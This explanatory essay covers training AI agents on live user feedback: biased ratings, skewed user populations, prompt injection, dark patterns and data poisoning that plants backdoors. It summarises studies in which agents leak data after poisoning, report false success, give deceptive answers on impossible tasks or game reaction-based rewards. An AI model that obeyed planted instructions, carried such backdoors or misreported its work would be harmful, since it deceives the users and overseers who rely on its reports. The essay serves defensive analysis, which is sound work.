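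The promise about blocking launches faced a harder test in August 2026, when OpenAI had conflicting results on a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a test using long, deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm with simulated users. The share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose significantly, in the statistical sense, from 3.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

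That decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulated conversations were built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so they do not estimate everyday rates, and the live experiments tested for undesirable responses rather than user satisfaction. Still, a live experiment can easily miss a change in responses this rare. OpenAI's published tests for the release also cover emotional reliance but have no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the earlier improvement has lasted.

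### What an average can hide

An A/B test usually compares averages, and an average can rise while some people are much worse off. Suppose a new agent raises satisfaction scores by 0.05 points for 98% of users and lowers them by a full point for the other 2%. The average change is $0.98\times0.05-0.02\times1=0.029$, so the new agent wins the test.

More generally, let a fraction $f$ of users lose $h$ each while everyone else gains $g$. The average still rises as long as

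$$h<\frac{1-f}{f}\,g$$

If 2% of users are badly served ($f$ = 0.02), each of them can lose up to 49 times as much as each other user gains without the average turning negative. If one user in 1,000 is badly served, the limit is 999 times. A larger test does not help, because it only measures the same misleading average more precisely.

This calculation assumes that badly served users give bad ratings. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the vulnerable 2% of users gave good ratings instead, and harm of that kind raises the average rating.

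In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, an A/B test on a real product favoured a hack, since the chatbot version that received the most hearts also said goodbye most often. Han and colleagues found the hack by reading the responses. In some conversations, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot answered every message with another goodbye. Even with the smaller weight on hearts, 2.0% of responses already contained "bye", so more than half of the eventual increase had happened before the behaviour looked wrong to anyone.

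A test can also miss an increase in rare harms. Suppose a company gives each version to a million users, and the old one seriously harms one user in 100,000, or about 10 people. If the new one harms 50% more, it would harm about 15. But chance would produce a gap of at least five in roughly a third of such tests even if the two versions were equally harmful. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At that scale, the same increase would harm another 4,000 people.

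### Measurements that would catch it

Separate results for each group of users can reveal declines that don't show in the average. In a test with a million developers on each version, for example, the share whose code works might fall from 60% to 50% in one group of 20,000 and rise by half a percentage point for everyone else. The overall share would still rise by about 0.3 points, but the group's 10-point fall would be about 20 times the standard error, far too large to be chance.

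However, the company has to measure something other than approval. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a breakdown of ratings could have made the vulnerable users look like the most satisfied customers. Analysts also have to think of the right group to check. If they check 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about five false alarms, so they need a second test to confirm any findings. They can avoid guessing the group by comparing the worst-served 2% of users under each version, whoever those users are, but they need several sessions from each person for a reliable comparison.

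Delayed outcomes would expose hacks that users discover only later. For the sales export, the company could check after 30 days whether the code still works and whether anyone has had to turn the skipped test back on. That delay fits badly with Cursor's five-hour cycle, which allows up to 144 checkpoints in 30 days. The company could still keep a small random group of users on an old checkpoint for a month and compare their code with other users' code. The comparison would be too slow to stop one bad checkpoint, but it would show whether the training loop as a whole was drifting.

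Return visits are easy to count but are a poor choice of delayed outcome, since HH did well on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but a company that rewards heavy use still can't assume its heaviest users are doing well.

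A held-out audit checks sessions against a standard that is never used in the reward. Auditors could draw sessions at random, run every skipped test and compare the results with the agent's reports. If 2% of sessions contained a false report, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. For a fault that occurs in one session per 1,000, auditors would need to check about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. They need facts to check against, because an agent that has learned to sound convincing may convince them too. Some of this work can be done before release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used prompts that resembled its users' real traffic to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content.

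Companies can also set tasks whose right answer they know. For GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI built coding tasks with an obstacle that made them wholly or partly impossible, and disabled tools that other tasks required. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. On a coding test, the model gave deceptive responses 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. On a test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. The method works only if the trainers know that the task can't be done, which they usually don't in an ordinary live session. Rewarding the agent for giving up there would offer it the same escape as Composer's broken calls.

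More recent tests deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, some of them built after training had finished, that can stop a model before even the company's own staff use it widely. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise a test, and that finding no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. The company therefore also monitors the released model for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. Like Cursor's bug reports, this monitoring can reveal faults in live use, but it doesn't rely on users to notice them or make users' approval the reward.

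## Whose habits does the agent learn?

The reward comes from particular users, so the agent could suit some people and annoy others even if the company closed every loophole in the reward. A session enters the training record only if the person uses the agent, is on a plan that permits training, leaves the training setting on, trusts the agent with the task and reacts in a way the company can score. At each stage, some kinds of people drop out more than others. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the people and tasks in the training data and those the model later serves.

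Moderate differences in who tries the agent, who allows training and who gives usable reactions can combine into a large imbalance in the training data. Suppose a company wants to serve equal numbers of programmers and accountants. Half the programmers try the agent, compared with a tenth of the accountants. Of those who try it, 80% of programmers and 60% of accountants allow training. Half the programmers' sessions contain a usable reaction, compared with a quarter of the accountants'. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the company gets about 13 records from programmers for each one from an accountant, although no single gap is larger than five to one.

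### When early users outnumber everyone else

Suppose an agent could learn the habit of acting without asking first. Early users supply 90% of the records but will make up only 20% of the agent's eventual users. When the agent acts without asking, early users' reactions score +1 and everyone else's score −1. Asking first scores 0 with both groups.

In the records, acting without asking scores an average of $0.9-0.1=+0.8$, so training makes the agent stop asking. Among the eventual users, the average would be $0.2-0.8=-0.6$. The company's own figures would show an improvement even though it had trained a habit that four out of five of its future customers dislike.

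The standard correction is to weight each record by its group's share of the eventual users divided by its share of the records. The importance ratio corrects for records from an older model in the same way. Early users get a weight of $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$ and everyone else gets $0.8/0.1=8$. The weighted average is then $0.9\times0.22-0.1\times8\approx-0.6$, which is the correct average for the eventual users.

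The price is noise. A tenth of the records now carries 80% of the weight, so a few odd sessions from that tenth can swing the result. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give as precise an average. Since the weights here average 1, the effective fraction is one divided by the average squared weight:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{0.9\times0.22^2+0.1\times8^2}\approx0.16$$

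So 100,000 weighted sessions are only as useful as about 16,000 ordinary ones. That is a serious loss for a company like Cursor, which already needs large batches to see any progress.

The weights also depend on a forecast of who will eventually use the agent. If early users make up a share $s$ of the eventual users, the true average is $s-(1-s)=2s-1$, so acting without asking is the better habit only if $s$ is above one half. A company that expects 60% and gets 20% will train the wrong habit. Weighting also assumes that the accountants who already use the agent resemble those who don't. They may well be the boldest accountants, and a weight of 8 would then amplify preferences that most accountants don't share.

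Weighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the data. Suppose no blind developer has used the agent because its display doesn't work with a screen reader. The formula would divide their share of eventual users by zero, and there are no sessions to weight. The company can either assume that blind developers would react as other developers do or recruit some.

A model could avoid this problem by behaving differently with different people, although the example treats acting without asking as a single habit. If it could recognise an accountant from the files in the project, it could learn to ask accountants before acting but not programmers, and the programmers' majority would matter much less. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to make a similar distinction, for a bad purpose, when only 2% of its users were vulnerable. The danger is greatest when the model can't tell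 the groups apart at the time it has to decide, as might happen with a new user's first request. For a habit this simple, the company could also offer a setting.

### Who uses agents, and for what

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the largest recent study of one agent's users. It compares use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, with use of ChatGPT. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on business plans and almost all of OpenAI's own staff.

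That small minority produces a lot of data. Codex accounted for 16.5% of the tokens generated for personal users across the two products, so the average Codex user got at least 20 times as many tokens from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. Part of that gap arises because agents generate more tokens than chatbots. But heavy users also dominate within a single profession. Codex produced 26.8% of the tokens for the average engineer on a business plan, but 88.3% of the tokens for all those engineers combined, because the engineers who use Codex tend to use AI most. A company that trains on every token it records is therefore training mainly on data from its heaviest users. It could cap the number of records from each person, which would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that a model learns more when the same amount of data comes from more people.

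Even research on agents' users can leave out people who refuse training. To estimate how hard people's requests were, Johnston and colleagues sampled 0.1% of personal accounts, including only those that allowed training. In that sample, the share of users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person a full day rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between people who allow training and people who refuse it, but the two groups probably differ in what work they have to protect.

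Two studies of Claude Code are more directly relevant to the invented example. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to prefer to let the agent start and then stop it when something looks wrong.

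People's habits do differ in the direction the example assumes, but only by a factor of two, not so much that one group loves what the other hates. Anthropic describes the change as trust that builds gradually. Some of it could also come from cautious people giving up before they reach 750 sessions, which would make experienced users' records a worse guide to newcomers.

The second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each person appeared to know about the task, rather than their job or programming skill. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert, so each request from an expert adds more to the record.

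Novices also give the agent less to learn from when things go wrong. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A trainer can give such a session a low score, but an expert who stays and explains the mistake also supplies a correction. An agent trained with a method such as OpenClaw-RL, which turns corrections into hints, would therefore learn more from experts, who need the least help.

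*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) gives some idea of what these missing corrections might contain. In the study, 31 people tried typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents often didn't work the way people expected and were poor at judging what they knew or needed to ask. Thirty-one people are far too few to train on, but they were enough to reveal a problem that data from a million experienced users could hide, because those users have learned to work around it.

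People also choose which tasks to hand over. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about present risks, but a trainer would have only about 8,000 examples, spread over every field, of the decisions where asking first matters most. The sample also over-represents jobs like programming that take many small steps, because it counts each call separately.

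*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. Personal tasks made up 55% of requests, and coursework and shopping together made up 22%. Early adopters, people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in digital or knowledge-based work were more likely to adopt the agent or use it actively. An agent trained on Comet's use would learn from different tasks than one trained on Codex's, but from a rather similar group of people.

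OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity each took part in the study of its own product. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, notes that earlier research shows the same link between use and national income, but warns that this research covers mostly American platforms. There is little evidence about users of Chinese agents, who may well differ.

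The mix of users and tasks is also changing quickly. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while the share spent on data analysis and writing doubled to about 20%. Retraining every few hours lets an agent learn from new kinds of users as they arrive, which a fixed dataset can't do. But if a company weights its training data to account for the mix of users and tasks, the weights it calculated in October would have been wrong by April.

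### Who reacts

Most people who use an agent never rate it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about a third of the developers rated anything. The sample excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, roughly the less active half of the assistant's users.

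Nam and colleagues also had a language model look for praise and frustration in what developers typed. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, which is much better coverage, but there were around seven negative turns for each positive one. People correct an agent because they need a better answer, and they have less reason to write back when it has done its job.

Such gaps can make a decent system look terrible. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which only 34% of ratings were positive, although the estimated share of satisfactory answers, after correction, was 83%. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If 83% of answers are good and people are 9.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, the positive share of ratings is

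$$\frac{0.83}{0.83+0.17\times9.5}\approx0.34$$

Other combinations also give 34%. A system with 60% good answers would produce that figure if its users were about three times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and so would a system with 34% good answers and no bias in which answers get rated. A company cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these systems it has.

Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all use, not its share of ratings. They tested this on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the measure of true quality and simulated users to supply the ratings. Their best version was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a plain average. But it needed outside knowledge about how often people give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down. Versions without that knowledge were off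 by 22 to 33 points, so most of the improvement came from having it.

People who rate may also differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both links were weak, and the sample was young, mostly male and recruited partly from forums for AI enthusiasts, so it is poor evidence about today's users. More than a third of the 78 people who had not used the rating features said they hadn't known about them, and this result may hold up better today.

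Implicit feedback doesn't require users to click, but it has its own gaps. As *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, a satisfied user may simply not copy an answer, and some answers invite a reaction more than others. A reward for copying would favour a block of code over an explanation that the user only had to read. Temperament can also affect the feedback. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in Anthropic's study of coding sessions, slightly above software engineers, but this may be partly because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they wanted. A reward that counted thanks would give slightly more weight to the habits of people who say thank you. It might also favour less pleasant people, since Liu and colleagues found, in two public collections of chats, slightly more toxic language in prompts that led to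 positive feedback than in prompts chosen at random.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closest to measuring how this affects a trained model. Hearts were rare and came mostly from people who were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with a heart to 10% of the reward model's training examples so that it had enough hearts to learn from. After training, the gains were largest in the emotional conversations where hearts had been most common, but the model became more cheerful with everyone, including the great majority who had never sent a heart. Han and colleagues didn't measure what those people thought of the change, and they couldn't have learned it from a reward based on hearts.

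### When dissatisfied people leave

An agent that suits its early users will tend to keep them and lose other people, whose reactions will be missing from the next round of data. The next model will then suit the early users even better. This is a slow case of performative prediction.

Continue the earlier example with 1,000 users, each supplying one record per round. Suppose 95% of the early users stay after each round but only 80% of the others do, and nobody new arrives:

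| Rounds | Users left | Share who are not early users | Weight needed for each of their records | Effective number of records |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 8 | 155 |
| 5 | 729 | 4.5% | 18 | 51 |
| 10 | 550 | 2.0% | 41 | 17 |

The company still has more than half its users, but its data are almost 90% less useful for learning what the eventual population wants. Its satisfaction figures also improve, because the people who complained have left and the remaining users are happier on average.

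This can happen even if the model starts out treating everyone equally. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated a classifier that was about equally accurate for two groups. Random fluctuations produced slightly fewer examples from one of them. Retraining then favoured the larger group, more of the smaller group quit, and after 500 rounds almost nobody in it remained. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) derives the same kind of spiral mathematically for cases where people stay or leave depending on how accurate the system is for them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of speech recognition. Non-native speakers whom it misunderstands may stop using it, and the developer then gets feedback only from native speakers.

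Retraining doesn't always make the data narrower, however. In a simulated recommender, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) found that repeated retraining made the sample more representative of both groups, but very quickly for one and much more slowly for the other. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports that classifiers retrained on later data became more accurate but also more biased, so someone tracking only average accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

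No one appears to have published a measurement of the full loop for agents, in which training on one set of users leads to a narrower set of users in the next round. There is weak evidence for one part of it. In the Google logs, developers who expressed more frustration over four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the following four. The correlation was only 0.15, and Nam and colleagues don't claim that frustration caused people to leave. Some may have finished the project they needed help with.

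Current growth figures are also evidence against the spiral. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and a product gaining that many newcomers can lose dissatisfied users and still collect a more varied set of records every month. The spiral is a bigger threat once growth slows, or in a workplace where the people who disliked the agent have already gone back to doing the job by hand. A company could check for it by tracking each month's new users separately and comparing who remains after six months, which would show the losses that overall growth hides.

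### Learning from one population on purpose

Jackson and colleagues see a narrow set of users as an advantage for the specialised versions of Composer that Cursor is exploring, rather than as the fault in the data described above.

The arithmetic of weighting supports them. If a bank's developers supply all the records for a model that only they will use, each group's share of the records can match its share of the users, in which case every weight is 1. If these developers want their agent to ask before every database command, the training is meant to teach it that habit, even though it would be irritating in a general agent that had picked it up from an unusual customer.

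One remaining problem is that an organisation has its own heavy and light users. If the bank's records resemble those of the engineers in OpenAI's study, a minority of enthusiasts will supply most of the records, and the agent may suit them better than it suits colleagues who were slow to try it.

A smaller population also gives less data. Cursor would need about 38,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 61% in the share of sessions that end in a commit, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A bank with 500 developers, each running four sessions a day, would take almost eight weeks to produce both sets. Cursor would probably have to start from a model trained on everyone and adjust it modestly using the bank's sessions, so the model would keep some of the general users' habits.

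GitHub makes nearly the opposite argument for its coding assistant, Copilot. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy*, GitHub says it trained its first models on public data and hand-written code samples, then added records from Microsoft's employees. From 24 April it would also train on the sessions of individual users who don't opt out, because it expected data from a wider group to improve the model for "a more diverse range of use cases".

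This is surely right, since Microsoft's engineers share tools, conventions and code reviewers, and a student or a freelancer may work quite differently. But the new records also have a gap, because GitHub leaves out its business and enterprise customers. Copilot would then learn from Microsoft staff and individual users, while also serving a great many other companies.

GitHub reports that adding Microsoft's data raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gives no figures and doesn't say whose acceptance rates rose. If they were those of Microsoft's own staff, the gain would be expected from training on their habits. If they were those of customers in general, habits learned from one company's engineers carried over well to other people, and selection is a smaller problem than the invented example suggests. The excluded customers would make a good test because they supply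 no records. If the next model raises their acceptance rates as much as those of the individuals who did supply records, what it learned applies well beyond the people it learned from.

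## Can hostile websites and users corrupt the signal?

The heavy users who dominate an agent's records skew them by accident, but other people have reasons to skew them on purpose. A shop profits if agents prefer it to its rivals, and a criminal profits if a coding agent learns an insecure habit. Neither needs access to the AI company's computers in a live training loop, because anyone who can influence a recorded session can influence the training data.

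A hostile website can do more harm if its effects spread beyond one session. Suppose a shop's owner hides text in its pages instructing visiting agents to add an extended warranty. This is a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that an agent treats as an instruction. If an agent obeys, the harm is limited to one customer paying for an unwanted warranty, unless the session enters the training data with a good score. That can happen if the customer doesn't notice the warranty and gives a thumbs-up. The next checkpoint may then be slightly more likely to add warranties for everyone, even at shops with no hidden text. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns.

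### From one bad session to a lasting habit

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, measured how much more often an injection succeeds after a model is trained on records of another model's work. They recorded a strong model doing customer-service tasks and tasks on copies of websites, with a planted injection telling it to send private information to an outside server. The model leaked the information in 5% of the customer-service records and 2.3% of the web records. They then trained smaller models to imitate the records. Before training, the same injection worked on the smaller models in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks. After training, it worked in 100% and 92%.

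The models' ordinary performance did not reveal this. Success on the customer-service tasks rose from 23% to 44%, which a developer would have taken for a clear improvement. The web records had also passed two automatic checks. One model inferred each session's goal, and another kept only the sessions that made sense for that goal.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the behaviour either. Boisvert and colleagues took a model with a similar backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and trained it further on 200 clean tasks with a reward for completing them. Its task success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but it still leaked data in more than 99% of tests with the trigger. The trigger never appeared in this extra training, so the reward could not discourage the leak. Even with the trigger present, the reward would not have helped much,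 because an agent can leak data and still finish the task. An attack that disrupts the task is easier to catch. With a backdoor that sent the agent to the attacker's website instead, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

These were small models imitating a stronger one, with no users involved. In training on live use, a poisoned session would also have to satisfy the user, which would screen out clumsy attacks but not attacks the user doesn't notice.

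The web already contains prompt injections, though most are fairly weak. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Site operators had written about 80% of them. Many were meant to protect content or expose bots, and others to improve somebody's reputation. In tests on 13 models, the highest rate of following the injections was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. The rate was about 1% or less when the model could see the page's structure. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed injections with unusual wording.

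*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates a more capable attack, which lets a page's author control where an agent clicks. The attack worked on three released agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. If an agent is trained on records of its live use, the attacker can therefore choose part of its training data.

### When a trick counts as success

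A website can also influence the reward without an injection, by making a bad result look good to the user or to the program that scores the session.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested agents in a copy of an online shop. In some tasks, the shop added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart or raised the total to 120% of the correct price. An automatic evaluator judged each task by the final status of the order, so an agent that missed the inflated price and paid counted as successful, while one that noticed and stopped did not. After a brief warning that websites may be untrustworthy, GPT-5.1 completed 59% of the tasks with inflated prices. It still missed the inflated price when instructed to check the total before paying.

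Shi and colleagues used the evaluator only for testing. If a company used it as a reward, policy-gradient training would make the agent overpay more often and stop to question the price less often. Customers may not be much better judges if they approve a purchase when the confirmation arrives and only read the bank statement weeks later.

Tricks of this kind are far more common than injections, because websites already use them on people. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, studied dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend. They cite a 2024 review in which consumer regulators found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. In experiments with six web agents, a single dark pattern worked 41% of the time, and the agents best at their tasks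 were the most susceptible. The agents' underlying models are now old, but GPT-5.1's failure with inflated prices suggests that newer models still have the problem.

### The shop that never fails

Live training could teach an agent to favour a dishonest shop. Suppose 70% of purchases at honest shops succeed and score 1, while the rest fail because an item is sold out or a card is rejected, and score 0. The average reward is then 0.7. A deceptive shop displays a confirmation whatever happens to the order, so every visit scores 1. While visits to it are rare, the baseline $b$ is about 0.7, and the policy-gradient rule reinforces each visit by about +0.3.

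A successful purchase at an honest shop also gets +0.3, but a failed one gets −0.7, so visits to honest shops average $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$. The deceptive shop has an advantage because it never reports a failure.

As the deceptive shop's share of purchases $d$ grows, the baseline rises to $0.7+0.3d$ and the advantage of a visit there shrinks to $0.3(1-d)$, which never becomes negative. At $d=0.5$, each visit to the deceptive shop still gets +0.15, while visits to honest shops average −0.15. Training also reinforces whatever the agent did on the way to the shop, such as clicking an advertisement or skipping the reviews, and those habits could lead it to other dishonest shops.

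The effect will be small if few agents visit, so the owner has a reason to attract them. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) simulated an agent that manages a person's social media account and likes posts. The feed favoured posts similar to those the agent had already liked. An attacker who knew the person's profile added posts, some very close to the person's interests. Once the agent liked some of these, the feed offered more, and the attacker's posts could eventually dominate it, including posts too far from the person's interests to have appeared otherwise.

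The agent's weights didn't change in this experiment. But if a company trained on the account's records, the training data would be full of the attacker's material, all of which would appear to match the agent's preferences.

Customers may also be unable to see what the agent saw. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes websites that detect a visiting agent and serve it a different page from the one people see. A customer who checked the deceptive shop afterwards would find nothing wrong.

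### Votes from ordinary users

Hostile users can attack the signal more directly, by voting. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could plant a false fact or a bad habit in a model. Such a user can't write the model's answers, but can phrase requests so that the model sometimes gives the wanted answer, and then approve it. Hillel and colleagues simulated the resulting records, mixed 200 of them with 1,800 ordinary ones, and used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

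They first measured what an insider could do by writing the poisoned examples directly. With 10% of the data poisoned in this way, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper bound on the attack, and ordinary users' votes had much less effect:

| What the votes promoted | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
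|---|---|---|
| Claims about something fictional | 51–65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so 53% is close to chance. The 60% for insecure code is much more worrying, because writing code is open-ended and a large part of what agents do. In those answers, the model switched off a standard security check.

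The false facts were harder to plant. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 records, the model repeated the false facts in only 16% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a behaviour the model already has than to overturn what it knows. The training method also seems to matter. They report that DPO produced effects of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, though they describe these as comparable to KTO's.

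The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed throughout, so a company couldn't rely on such a test to detect the attack. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards in commercial systems.

### How many records an attacker needs

One user could hardly supply 10% of a large company's data. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each cast one vote a week, 10% of the votes would be 800,000. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor collects billions of tokens for its coding agent in each five-hour cycle. If a cycle used two billion tokens and each session had 100,000, an attacker would need to supply 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions within five hours.

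However, the share of poisoned records may matter less than their number. In Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice test on financial news, attacks still succeeded 73% of the time with 100 poisoned records among 10,000 ordinary ones.

Stronger evidence comes from models trained from scratch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack took 250 poisoned documents at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. The paper also found that in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, the number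 of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned records directly into agents' training data and found a sharp threshold. On the customer-service tasks, 40 records had no effect, 80 produced a leak in about 1% of tests, and 100 produced a leak in 97%. On the web tasks, the attack began to work at about 225 records.

A few hundred poisoned records may not be enough to change every habit. Clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't contradict the backdoor. But an attacker who wants an agent to write insecure code for everyone has to counteract every ordinary session in which secure code earned a good reward. Hillel and colleagues diluted their poisoned data with general conversations, which probably did little to counteract a false claim about the stock market. A coding company's logs would probably do more to counteract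 an insecure habit.

Random sampling also makes an attack harder for a hostile user. If the company trains on one session in 100, the user has to run about 25,000 sessions to get 250 into the data. A popular website can reach that number much more easily, because thousands of honest customers send their agents there, and it can keep doing so for months. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in several successive updates before it learns the behaviour. If so, a burst of fake sessions in one cycle would have less effect than a steady supply of poisoned sessions from a popular website.

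Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study the cost of such attacks mathematically. Their attacker can alter the reward that the learner receives after any action, and pays for the total size of the changes:

$$C=\sum_t |r_t-\hat r_t|$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward for action $t$ and $\hat r_t$ is the altered one. An attacker can keep the alterations smallest by leaving the reward for the behaviour the attacker wants alone and altering the rewards for the alternatives. Once the learner has mostly adopted that behaviour, there is little left to alter, so the total amount of alteration grows more slowly than the number of sessions.

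Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that this attack works only if some permitted set of altered rewards would make the behaviour the attacker wants strictly better than every alternative. Otherwise, the amount of tampering required grows in proportion to the number of sessions, even if the learner's algorithm has no special protection. For example, if the learner's internal description of a deceptive shop is identical to that of an honest one, bad ratings for the honest shop count equally against the deceptive one, and the attack fails. The proof assumes that rewards are a linear function of these descriptions, which isn't true of language models.

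In the theory, the shop that never fails uses the approach that takes more manipulation, because it has to inflate its own reward at every visit. But displaying a false confirmation takes almost no effort. A shop that recruited fake customers to vote against its rivals would be closer to the approach that takes less manipulation.

### Limits and source tracking

A company can cap how much any one account contributes to training. This should stop a lone user, though someone with hundreds of accounts could get round it, and would have to pay for them if they need subscriptions. The cap doesn't stop a hostile website, because the sessions that visit it come from many customers. The company would also need to limit the number of records that involve any one site. Perhaps it should also limit those that contain any one piece of text, since Khodayari and colleagues found a single injection template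 on 1,018 hosts.

Source tracking means recording which accounts, pages and files contributed to each session. The company has to store each page as the agent received it, because the site may show people a different version. If the company later discovers that a shop is dishonest, it can find every session that involved the shop.

Deleting those sessions isn't enough, because they have already changed the weights. Boisvert and colleagues trained some heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a different backdoor, but slowly. It is safer to go back to a checkpoint from before the first bad session and train again from there. A company that took a month to discover the shop could lose a month of live training. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents,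 adds that records of where a model and its data came from don't by themselves establish that the model behaves safely.

### Checking what really happened

A reward based on the true outcome is a better defence against false success, because the company doesn't have to recognise the trick. For example, a program could catch the inflated prices in Shi and colleagues' shop by comparing the amount charged with the listed price.

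The shop that never fails is harder to catch, because the company has to find out whether the goods arrived. Suppose only 40% of the shop's orders arrive. If the company checked every order and scored the false confirmations as 0, the shop's average reward would fall from 1 to 0.4, below the 0.7 for honest shops. If the company checked a random fraction $c$ of orders, the average would be $1-0.6c$, so it would have to check more than half of them to bring the average below 0.7.

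A larger penalty would reduce the number of checks. If a false confirmation scores $-P$ when the company catches it, the deceptive shop does worse than honest ones as long as

$$c>\frac{0.5}{1+P}$$

With a penalty of 9, the company needs to check only slightly more than 5% of orders. But rare, heavy penalties make an already noisy signal noisier. Deliveries also take days, so by the time the company knows the outcome, the model that produced the session has been replaced many times.

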